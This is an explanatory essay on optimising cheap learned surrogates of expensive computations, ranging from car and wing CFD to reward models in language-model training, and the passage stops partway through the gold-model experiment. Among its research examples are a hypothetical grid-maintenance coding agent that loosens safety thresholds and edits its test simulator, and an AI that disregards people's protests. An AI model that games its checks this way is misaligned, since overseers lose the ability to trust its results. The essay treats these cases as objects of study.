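# Optimising a cheap learned proxy for an expensive computation that stands in for a real goal

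## The three levels of objective and why optimisers are stacked on them

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of candidates, such as car bodies, aircraft wings or answers to a question, for the one with the best score. Often the score that people care about is too slow or too expensive to obtain during the search, so they substitute a computation for it. When that computation is also too slow, they fit a faster model to its results and use the model in the search instead. Engineers have long designed aircraft and cars this way. Language-model training, game-playing programs and the design of gene circuits for living cells now use the same approach.

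### Goal, reference computation and surrogate

The goal, G, is what people actually want from a design, answer or action, scored in the real world. A car manufacturer, for example, wants a body with low air resistance, or drag, on real roads, with wind, traffic and turning wheels. Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrivAerML*, a public collection of 500 simulated car shapes, that drag affects the emissions of a petrol car and the range of an electric one.

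Nobody can build and drive thousands of bodies, so aerodynamicists compute the airflow. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the space around the car into small cells, about 160 million of them in DrivAerML, and solves the equations of fluid motion across them. This simulation is the reference computation, R, which is the expensive simulation, search or judgement that people treat as the standard and that stands in for the goal. *CANTO* (Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on the simulations of 400 of the DrivAerML cars. For a new body, the network predicts pressures and air speeds without solving the equations, and the drag follows from them. The network is the surrogate, S, which is the fast model, usually learned from samples of the reference computation, that the optimiser queries.

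Two differences matter for any candidate x:

- surrogate error = S(x) − R(x)
- reference error = R(x) − G(x)

The subtraction needs a common scale, and for cars this can be the drag coefficient, which is drag adjusted for the car's frontal area and speed. Suppose the network predicts 0.250 for a new body and the simulation gives 0.262. The surrogate error is −0.012, which the engineers measured by running one simulation. The measurement is not exact, because Ashton and colleagues stopped each run once the statistical uncertainty in the drag coefficient reached about ±0.0015.

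The reference error is different because repeating the simulation can't reveal it. The DrivAerML cars have fixed wheels and sealed cooling inlets, a simplification carried over from an industry workshop, although wheel rotation affects the airflow. If a car body scores well only because its wheels don't turn, it will get the same good score every time the simulation is run. Evidence of the mistake has to come from road tests or, less directly, from a wind tunnel, which approximates the road.

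Fidelity is how closely a model reproduces the quantity it stands in for, and higher fidelity usually takes more computing time or money. Which model counts as the reference depends on the job. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger) defines a high-fidelity model as one with the accuracy that the current task needs. For example, *Multifidelity Graph Neural Networks for 3D Flow Prediction in Aircraft Design Optimization* (Sperry, Bryson and Hwang, 2026) uses RANS, a method that averages turbulence over time, as the reference for an aircraft at cruise. The DrivAerML team instead treats RANS as the option that needs less computation but is unreliable where air breaks away from the surface. For wings with flaps extended for landing, *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) resolves much of the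 turbulence directly on 300 to 500 million cells, because RANS predicts such flows poorly.

The faster model also doesn't have to be a neural network. Peherstorfer and colleagues sort faster models into three types: simplified models, which leave out some of the physics or use a coarser grid; projection-based models, which compress the governing equations mathematically; and data-fit models, which need only a list of inputs and outputs from the slower model. Learned surrogates are data-fit models, and they are attractive partly because building one requires no access to the simulator's inner workings.

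### What an evaluation costs

Peherstorfer and colleagues describe optimisation as an outer loop around a model, in which the optimiser proposes an input, the model returns an output, and the cycle repeats until there is a final design. The number of repeats can grow very quickly with the number of design parameters. DrivAerML has 16 shape parameters, so trying two settings of each in every combination would mean simulating 65,536 cars. One simulation took about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, so running them one after another on that machine would take roughly 300 years. The CANTO network needs about 160 seconds per car on one graphics processor, so the same sweep would take about four months on that processor, excluding the time to prepare the geometry files.

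Good optimisers do not try every combination, but they still need many evaluations. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests search methods on aircraft wings with 38 variables, and allows each run up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 CFD evaluations. A prediction takes about a second, while a CFD evaluation averages about 30 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). Running CFD on all 4,096 candidates would take around 125,000 core-hours, compared with under 1,000 for the permitted 32. Operating conditions add further computation. According to *Faster by Design* (2026), a single high-fidelity simulation of a complete race car typically takes thousands of core-hours, and teams want results across ride height, pitch, roll and steering angle as well as across shapes.

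Building a surrogate takes compute before the search starts. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) gives figures for a family of pointed nose shapes. One simulation takes about 8,300 core-hours. The training data took at most 310,000 core-hours, equivalent to about 37 simulations. Simulating all 1,001 candidates in the sweep would have taken 8.3 million core-hours, or more than two years if run one after another on the same machine. A surrogate saves compute when the search is large compared with the training set, but would have wasted it in a search of thirty designs.

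Sperry and colleagues timed several models on one aircraft. Their RANS simulation took 149 seconds. A simulation of the same flow without viscosity took 15.9 seconds, and its drag differed from the RANS value by about 8 per cent. The learned network took 1.1 seconds and differed by about 12 per cent. A panel method, a much older technique that ignores both viscosity and the compression of air, took 0.38 seconds and differed by 73 per cent. Some models ran on graphics processors and others on ordinary ones, so the ratios between the times are rough. The learned network was appealing because it came much closer to the RANS drag than the faster panel method did, and still took only about a second.

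Besides speed, a surrogate can supply gradients, which measure how the score changes when each variable changes slightly. Many optimisers work by following gradients. In Sperry and colleagues' set-up, the network provided gradients, which the RANS solver did not.

### A rocket, and two places to put a cheap model

David Manheim, who studies how proxies fail under optimisation, uses rocket design to explain why optimisers are stacked. The designers begin with equations simple enough to give the best answer directly, without a search. They use these to settle broad questions, such as whether a Moon mission should fly as one craft or as a rocket with a separate lander, and which family of flight paths to consider.

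Next the designers simulate many detailed designs and paths and search among them, for example to find a rocket that carries enough fuel plus a margin, but not much more. The search leaves out anything the simulation omits. In Manheim's example, a team that omits the link between temperature and the brittleness of the O-rings may choose a design that fails at some temperatures. The team next builds hardware and tests it, often to destruction, then uses the results to update the simulation before choosing the next version to build.

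In the last stage, the launch, a guidance system fires the engines to keep the rocket near the path the designers chose. It has to act in real time, so it uses simplified physics. If it measures that the engines deliver 98 per cent of the expected thrust, it might correct a number in its model, but it probably isn't allowed to change the plan to orbit twice before landing instead of once, even if that would be better. The design process is the outer optimiser, which is the process that designs or trains a system. The guidance system is an inner optimiser, which is a search or controller that runs inside the resulting system. Engineers wrote this guidance system by hand, but training can also produce inner optimisers that nobody wrote.

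Cheap models are used early in the process and again at the end, but in different positions. During design, a slower and better method follows the cheap model, and its results can override the cheap model's. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) recommends this approach under the name "screen-and-escalate". The surrogate ranks large batches of shapes, engineers run CFD on a few of the top ones and any on which the surrogate's confidence is low, and CFD remains "the judge of record". Leibovici and colleagues did much the same with the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape common in aerodynamics research. Their optimiser used the network's predictions, and they then ran the simulation on the shapes it had found. On these shapes, where the surrogate's accuracy matters, the predictions were within 2.2 per cent of the simulated values.

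There is no such step in flight. Engineers can compare the guidance system's physics with better models before launch, on whatever flights they think to try, but once the rocket is in the air each command goes straight to the engines. A car could have the same arrangement if a small version of the drag network were installed in it to adjust a movable rear wing from moment to moment. The 40-hour simulation would still exist, but it would be too slow to check those adjustments during a drive.

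### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* describes the general difference between selection and control. A selection process can construct any candidate, get feedback on it and try again. Evaluating one candidate does not change the quality of the next, and only the final choice matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly changes a candidate and compares scores. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It follows only one path, each correction changes which corrections remain possible, and full feedback arrives too late to use.

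This decides whether anyone can catch an error in time. Selection leaves time between finding a candidate and relying on it, so an engineer can run R on the finalist first. If the surrogate's score was wrong, the team has wasted one simulation and discards the design. Control leaves no time for this check, so the first sign of an error in the proxy is its consequence. Selection protects a team only if it runs the check, and a team that builds the surrogate's favourite without re-running the simulation is as exposed as the missile. The simulation also has to return an answer. In WingBench, 4,009 of 6,629 requests for CFD ended without a score, most often because the software could not build a usable grid of cells around the proposed wing. Even a completed check does not catch reference error, because running R again repeats R's own mistakes.

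The boundary between selection and control is not sharp, and Demski admits to remaining somewhat confused about it. Selection becomes more like control as candidates get harder to evaluate, and someone who can't test any has to commit to one option untested. One can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game is final, but it chooses each move by searching through many imagined ones. That search can do only as well as its model of the game allows, while the program as a whole is judged by the result of the real game. Designers also use search to produce controllers, for example by training a robot's neural network inside a physics simulation. Most of the systems that matter for stacked objectives mix selection and control in ways like these, so it helps to ask whether anything checks each proxy model's output before that output has effects.

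The harm an unchecked error does depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a search pushes on its score. Researchers can measure this pressure by the number of candidates compared or, as is common in language-model training, by KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model's distribution of outputs from its starting point. Strong pressure tends to carry a search off-distribution, to candidates unlike the examples used to fit the surrogate. Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a measure in place of a goal tends to break the relation that made the measure a useful stand-in. Researchers often express the damage as regret, the score lost by choosing one candidate instead of the best available one.

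The same three levels recur outside aerodynamics, with local differences. In language-model training, the surrogate is a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which a judge would prefer. In Go, the surrogate is part of the finished program, which uses it at every move. Go is also unusual in that the goal is trivial to score once the game is over. Genetic circuits are sets of genes that make a cell respond only to chosen combinations of inputs. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) scores designs for them on five levels of simulation, from a bare check of the wiring up to models of cell-to-cell variation, growth burden and speed of response. The surrogate there is a simple physical model that isn't learned. Flynn estimates that one growth-burden evaluation takes as much computation as 2.2 runs of the simple model, and one evaluation of cell-to-cell variation as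 much as 67.4. The parameters come from laboratory measurements of single gates, the building blocks of a circuit. Flynn has no laboratory measurement of a whole circuit, so the size of the reference error is unknown.

| Field | Goal (G) | Reference computation (R) | Surrogate (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing design | Low drag for the required lift, in flight | CFD simulation of the airflow | Network trained on earlier simulations |
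| Language-model training | Answers that are true and useful to the people asking | A judge's comparison of answers | Reward model |
| Go | Winning the game | Long search through possible continuations | Network's immediate estimate of who is ahead |
| Genetic circuits | A living cell that performs the intended function well | Detailed simulators of cell-to-cell variation, growth burden and response speed | Simple simulator of average steady-state behaviour |

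## How errors pass through the levels and how search finds them

An optimiser that queries a surrogate returns the candidate with the highest S, but its users want the one with the highest G. Their loss depends on the surrogate error and the reference error, mainly at a few candidates, and search tends to select candidates where these errors are large.

### What an error costs

Take scores for which higher is better. The total error at a candidate x is the sum of the errors on the two links:

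e(x) = S(x) − G(x) = (S(x) − R(x)) + (R(x) − G(x))

Let "chosen" be the candidate with the highest S and "best" the one with the highest G. Since G is S minus e, the regret is

G(best) − G(chosen) = [S(best) − S(chosen)] + [e(chosen) − e(best)]

The optimiser picked the candidate with the highest S, so the first bracket can't be positive and the regret is at most e(chosen) − e(best). In the worst case, S is too high for the chosen candidate and too low for the best one, both by the largest possible amount, so the regret is at most twice the sum of the largest surrogate error and the largest reference error.

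If a drag network's predictions are always within 0.005 of the simulated drag, and the simulated drag is always within 0.010 of the drag on the road, regret can reach 0.030. A perfect network would lower this limit to 0.020. The rest comes from the simulation's own error, which improving the network can't reduce.

An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect their ranking, because it cancels when one candidate's result is subtracted from another's. If fixed wheels lowered the simulated drag of every car by 0.015, the cars would stay in the same order. Fixing the wheels can change the order only if wheel rotation affects the drag of some bodies more than others.

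Average accuracy gives much weaker protection than a worst-case limit. Engineers often report R², the share of the variation in the true scores that a model's predictions explain. Imagine 10,000 designs with R scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a surrogate that is exact for all of them except the worst, which it scores at 1.01. Its R² is 0.999, but the optimiser picks the worst design. If the surrogate had scored that design at −1.01 instead, its mean squared error would have been the same, but the optimiser would have picked the best design. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove general versions of both results in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* They also fitted 432 surrogates on design tasks where they already knew every true score. The rank correlation between a surrogate's R² and the regret it caused fell as low as 0.33.

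### Two good links can make a poor chain

A team may check each link separately, comparing the network with the simulation on some cars and the simulation with a wind tunnel on others. Suppose the correlation between S and R is a, and the correlation between R and G is b. The correlation between S and G can then be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

To see why, put all three scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. S is then aR plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − a²), and G is bR plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − b²). Neither remainder is correlated with R. The correlation between S and G is ab, from their shared dependence on R, plus the covariance of the two remainders. That covariance can be positive or negative, and the team's separate checks don't measure it.

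If the surrogate's correlation with the simulation and the simulation's correlation with the goal are both 0.9, the surrogate's correlation with the goal is 0.81 when the errors at the two levels are unrelated, and 0.62 in the worst case. If both correlations are 0.7, it is 0.49 when the errors are unrelated and about zero in the worst case, so a surrogate that tracks the simulation fairly well may not predict the goal at all. The worst case arises when the surrogate overrates the same designs that the simulation overrates. For example, the simulation might overrate smooth underbodies, and the surrogate might overrate them even more.

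The formula can also be read geometrically, with each correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, and in the worst case the angles add up. Two such links make about 52 degrees, whose cosine is 0.62. A third would make about 78 degrees and lower the correlation to 0.22.

### The optimiser's curse

A correlation is calculated over all the candidates, but an optimiser uses only the top one. Suppose G is normally distributed across candidates, with mean 0 and variance 1. R is G plus independent normal noise of variance 1, and S is R plus more independent noise of variance 1, so S has variance 3.

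The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest S among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × √3, or 4.34. G, the reference error and the surrogate error contribute equally to the variance of S, so on average each accounts for a third of the winning score.

| | Highest S of 100 candidates | Highest S of 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Score on S | 4.34 | 6.67 |
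| Score on R | 2.90 | 4.45 |
| Score on G | 1.45 | 2.22 |
| Highest G available | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Regret | 1.06 | 1.63 |

The surrogate in this example is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all candidates. But picking the highest S selects for errors that raise the score as well as for good designs, so the winner's score is too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment for whoever picks it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the disappointment for options whose true values differ. It still shrinks as the values move apart, because the winner then depends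 more on real differences.

With a chain of two links, rerunning R reveals only half of the shortfall. When an engineer simulates the winner of the 100, its score falls from 4.34 to 2.90, but G is still 1.45 lower than that. The search selected for lucky errors in both the surrogate and the reference, and simulating the winner exposes only the surrogate's.

Disappointment and regret are different quantities. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, treats them as separate targets that need separate corrections. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, the disappointment is 0.85 but the regret is zero, because no other option was better. In the table, the winner of 100 has a disappointment of 2.90 and a regret of 1.06.

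Smith and Winkler correct each estimate by pulling it towards a prior expectation, and they pull noisier estimates further. In the example, dividing S by three gives the right expectation for G but leaves the ranking unchanged, because every candidate is equally noisy. This correction requires knowing the size of both errors. A team that had measured only the surrogate error would multiply S by two thirds, expect 2.90 and get 1.45.

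When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which option is chosen. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes five actions that are worth $10 each and five that lose $20 each. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the first group and $100 for the second. A losing action has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Lowering the noisy estimates would fix this if the team had the noise levels right, but after that correction a wide search will tend to favour options whose noise the team has underestimated.

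The curse grows slowly as the search widens. Ma and Zhao prove that if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate at the chosen candidate is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the spread of the errors and N is the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by about 41 per cent. In the table, the same increase raised G from 1.45 to 2.22, so the extra search helped, but much less than the rise in S suggested.

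### Why search leaves the training data

The example gave every candidate the same amount of noise, but a learned surrogate is usually most accurate near the designs in its training set. Yang and colleagues observe that in WingBench the surrogate's error varies most away from the training wings, which is where optimisation moves the design.

One reason is that very good designs are unusual. Suppose the car the surrogate rates best has all 16 of DrivAerML's shape parameters in the better half of their ranges. That region is 1/65,536 of the design space, so 400 training cars drawn at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including a car from it. The network has to extrapolate from cars that have only some of these settings.

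Another reason is that inaccurate regions attract the search even if they contain no good designs. The surrogate's errors are larger there in both directions, but the optimiser discards designs that score far too low and keeps those that score far too high. A search that follows gradients is also drawn to overrated designs, as Arbital points out, because the score rises towards them.

Rare errors can therefore determine which design a search chooses while barely affecting a test of the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one design in 1,000. A test on 100 random designs has a 90 per cent chance of including none of the overrated ones. A search through 4,096 candidates, the WingBench budget, would include about four, and it will choose one of them if the surrogate ranks them highest. Ma and Zhao prove that when a surrogate overrates a fraction p of candidates, the chance that a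 search through N candidates chooses one of them can grow in proportion to N times p until it is close to certain. Yang and colleagues add that nothing steers the search away from wings for which the CFD would fail to return a score, since the surrogate scores them like any others.

New runs of R near the favoured designs can correct the surrogate there, but they don't correct R's own error. Arbital makes this point about a hypothetical AI with three levels: the AI's current estimate of its target, the formal target its designers wrote down, and what people truly value. Learning brings the estimate closer to the formal target but doesn't bring that target closer to people's true values. Learning can even remove a safeguard. In Arbital's example, the designers define human values by what human brains want. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about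 the target and acts cautiously. Once it understands brains exactly, it finds that the definition as written implies feeding people heroin, and it can learn nothing new about the target from their protests.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its relation to a goal. The paper considers a single measure and a single goal, but each of the four can occur between the learned proxy and the expensive computation, or between that computation and the real goal.

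Regressional Goodhart is the optimiser's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. Between S and R, the noise is scatter in the network's predictions, which more simulations can reduce. Between R and G, it might be a judge's random mistakes when comparing answers. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this effect occurs with every inexact measure.

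In extremal Goodhart, the relation that held for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. The model may be too simple, such as a low-degree polynomial that leaves out terms too small to notice in the observed range but large outside it. Surrogates usually fail this way far from their training data. Or a different process may take over past some boundary, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. RANS has such a boundary where air separates from a surface. An optimiser that keeps increasing a wing's lift can cross this boundary, and replacing RANS with a perfect surrogate would not change where it crosses.

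Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the world changes the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind. For the link between R and G, suppose people who know an answer tend to sound confident, so a judge has come to prefer confident answers. Training a language model to sound confident raises its score without teaching it anything. For the link between S and R, suppose the low-roofed cars in a training set also had tapered tails. The network may attribute to the roof a reduction in drag that came from the tail, and an optimiser that lowers only the roof will then reduce drag in the simulation much less than the network predicts. Picking a low-roofed car from the existing set would have worked, because its tail would have been tapered too.

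Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. If suppliers know that a manufacturer ranks their designs with a network, they can look for shapes that the network overrates, but the manufacturer can detect the overrating by running the simulation. Suppliers who know what the simulation leaves out can exploit those omissions instead, and running the simulation will not reveal it. An ordinary search algorithm finds many of the same errors without having any aims, because the designs that exploit them score well.

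### Less good, harmful and catastrophic

In the example with normal noise, more search always produced a better design on average. We can't use regret to tell whether more search can make the outcome worse, because regret compares the outcome only with the best one available. In the table, regret rose from 1.06 to 1.63 while G improved.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other points of comparison. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the system, and anything below it is harmful. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If a player has spent a long time building a city in the game Minecraft, the baseline is that city and its continued growth, while the orthogonal outcome might be a world of randomly placed blocks. A robot that knocks over a vase reduces value slightly below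 the baseline. A catastrophe reduces it much of the way to the orthogonal value, which would mean undoing most of what people had built.

More search can therefore fail by producing a lower G than a shorter search would, or by pushing G below the baseline. Several theories describe when these failures happen, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

### Heavy and light tails

How often very large errors occur can determine whether more search keeps helping. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the goal plus an independent error, keep only candidates that score above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit.

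If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and G has no upper limit, the average G of the surviving candidates grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than G's, the average G falls back to what it was before any selection, because an enormous score most likely comes from an ordinary design with one enormous error. Moderate selection may still help, so more search can lower G past some point. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to losing all the gains, and under these assumptions the outcome is no worse than picking at random.

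Heavy-tailed errors can be enough to mislead the search even if they occur in only one link of the chain, either between the proxy and the computation or between the computation and the goal. For example, a flow solver might very occasionally fail to converge and return an absurdly low drag. A surrogate that accurately reproduces the solver's output will reproduce those errors too, and a long enough search will find them.

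Language-model training usually limits a search by penalising KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty does not rule out a policy that raises its score through errors alone. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises the average error by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers raises the average by the same amount, at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. By making the errors larger and rarer, a policy can raise its score by a fixed amount while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

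Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, although the scores of random strings were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings with very high rewards. If a model produced the best one they found 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026, so these strings gave no way to gain much reward at a low KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, so heavier tails may exist elsewhere.

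Light-tailed errors would be reassuring if they were independent of quality, but they probably aren't. Measured reward models lead to worse answers under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality depend on each other. In their example, quality G is standard normal. The score contains noise with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with G between −1 and 1, and is exact for all the others. A score above 6 is then over a million times likelier to come from a middling candidate with lucky noise than from a candidate whose G exceeds 6. However far the threshold rises, the average G of the candidates above it stays at 1 or below. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection among the middling candidates favours those near the top of the band.) If the same noise affected every candidate, the average G would grow without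 limit as the threshold rose, so making the score exact for the best candidates makes the result of a hard search worse.

### Leaving something out of the score

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model the state of the world as a list of features, all of them good, where having more of any feature uses up more of a limited resource. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy omits some. They prove that fully maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resource used on an omitted feature could instead increase one the proxy includes. The philosopher Neth restates and criticises this model in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

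Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True value is x + y, subject to the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. It is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), where it is 6.64. Maximising a proxy that includes only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), where true value is 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), where true value is 6, but a slight gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), where it is 4.

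Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm, called Compactness, is roughly that a feature that keeps changing in any direction must eventually either break the budget or lower true value without limit. Neth finds this too weak, because the theorem shows only that harm would follow if some omitted feature could fall low enough. The example satisfies Compactness, but starting at (2, 2) leads to an improvement because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any true value with a floor, even though omitting something important can clearly do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

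Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It requires that the proxy omit some feature that is above its minimum today and matters so much that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than leaving them alone. The start at (3, 3) meets the condition and the start at (2, 2) does not. Designers can check the condition for their own scores. If a drag score ignores engine cooling, for example, they can ask whether any feasible car with the least possible cooling would be worse than the car they already sell. The result covers only where a full optimisation ends up, not how soon the decline begins.

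The omission is usually in how R represents G. A surrogate trained on a simulation with sealed cooling inlets will leave out cooling too, however closely it matches the simulation.

### Running into constraints

A proxy can also do harm if it omits nothing but weighs things differently from the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying to earn reward. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. Improving a policy according to a reward function means moving in that function's direction.

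If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it from inside the solid raises both. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Suppose the true reward points along (1, 0) and the proxy along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away. Each unit step inside the solid gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.6 of true reward. If the path reaches a face running along (−0.6, 0.8), each further step gains 0.28 of proxy and loses 0.6 of true reward. The true reward starts to fall because the face blocks the moves that raised both, even though the proxy is as accurate as before.

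As optimisation pressure increases, the path meets more faces, and each turn risks a decline in G. The risk is smaller when the angle between proxy and goal is small. In a chain of two links, the angle between S and R can add to the angle between R and G, just as with correlations. Two angles of 45 degrees can therefore total 90 degrees, which doesn't guarantee even an initial improvement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states, using proxies that mixed the true reward with a random one. As optimisation pressure increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often learned reward models fail.

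### A fixed objective and a very capable optimiser

The strongest claims about harm concern an extremely capable optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. An agent that wrote random code would be useless but fairly safe, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

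Their theorem concerns a designer who fixes a score for outcomes in advance, and an agent that understands its environment and maximises the score exactly. For the average result to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the score must carry at least this much information about the designer's true preferences:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance, across all single outcomes, that a capable agent could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability close to the true value that an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary score. Dividing by p accounts for the designer's need to describe more than one good outcome, since the environment may not allow a given one. A list that is likely to contain an attainable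 outcome has about 1/p entries.

If, for example, the safety threshold is 0.5, the value for the other coin is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the score must carry at least 2.3 billion bits. A large set of training data could hold that much, about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher figure. They argue that one outcome for the coding agent, a full record of everything it will observe, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

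The theorem also needs strong assumptions. True rewards must be independent across outcomes, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Real reward models depend on generalising between similar outcomes. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The requirement then stays just as large only if the outcomes in each group are all attainable or all unattainable together. What people value must also be independent of what the agent can bring about. This is hard to accept in full because people's past work shaped the world the agent starts from, as the same researchers emphasise in their definition of catastrophe. Finally, the theorem assumes that the score stays fixed once the agent starts to learn about its environment, whereas designers can often revise theirs.

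A chain of proxies makes the information requirement harder to meet. A surrogate fitted only to outputs of the expensive computation R can't contain more information about the real goal G than those outputs do, so training a larger network on the same outputs gets no closer to the bound.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on the number of bits the designer can supply, there is a score within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without knowing either the environment or the designer's preferences. The result requires that some of those uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof does not give designers a way to find a suitable level of pressure when they can't measure G.

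## Training language models against a learned model of a judge

No program can score most of a language model's answers for truth and usefulness, so developers train the model against a reward model fitted to a judge's ratings. When the judge is a program, researchers can score the same answers with both the judge and the reward model. They can then track how the surrogate error grows during training, in far more detail than a 40-hour car simulation allows.

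### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers begin with a policy, here a language model that already follows instructions because they trained it on examples of good answers. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a judge, either a person or a larger model, picks the better answer in each pair. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. The usual link between these numbers and the judge's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

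P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 should win 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices the judge made. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so researchers shift two reward models' scores to a common baseline before comparing them, for example by setting the starting policy's average to zero.

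The reward model can then improve the answers in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model selects one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the policy itself so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the most common objective:

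average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

A larger β penalises movement away from the starting policy more heavily. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is usually taken as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

The reward model is S, the judge's verdict is R, and the goal G is a true and useful answer. Developers can measure the surrogate error on new answers by sending them to the judge.

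RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes what usually happens when a training run goes too far, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. The reward keeps climbing and the run looks healthy, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The model typically gives long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this decline carefully. Fitting curves to it takes more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. This model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for its InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to these labels, and optimised a policy of 1.2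 billion parameters against each proxy. They could then score every resulting policy with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

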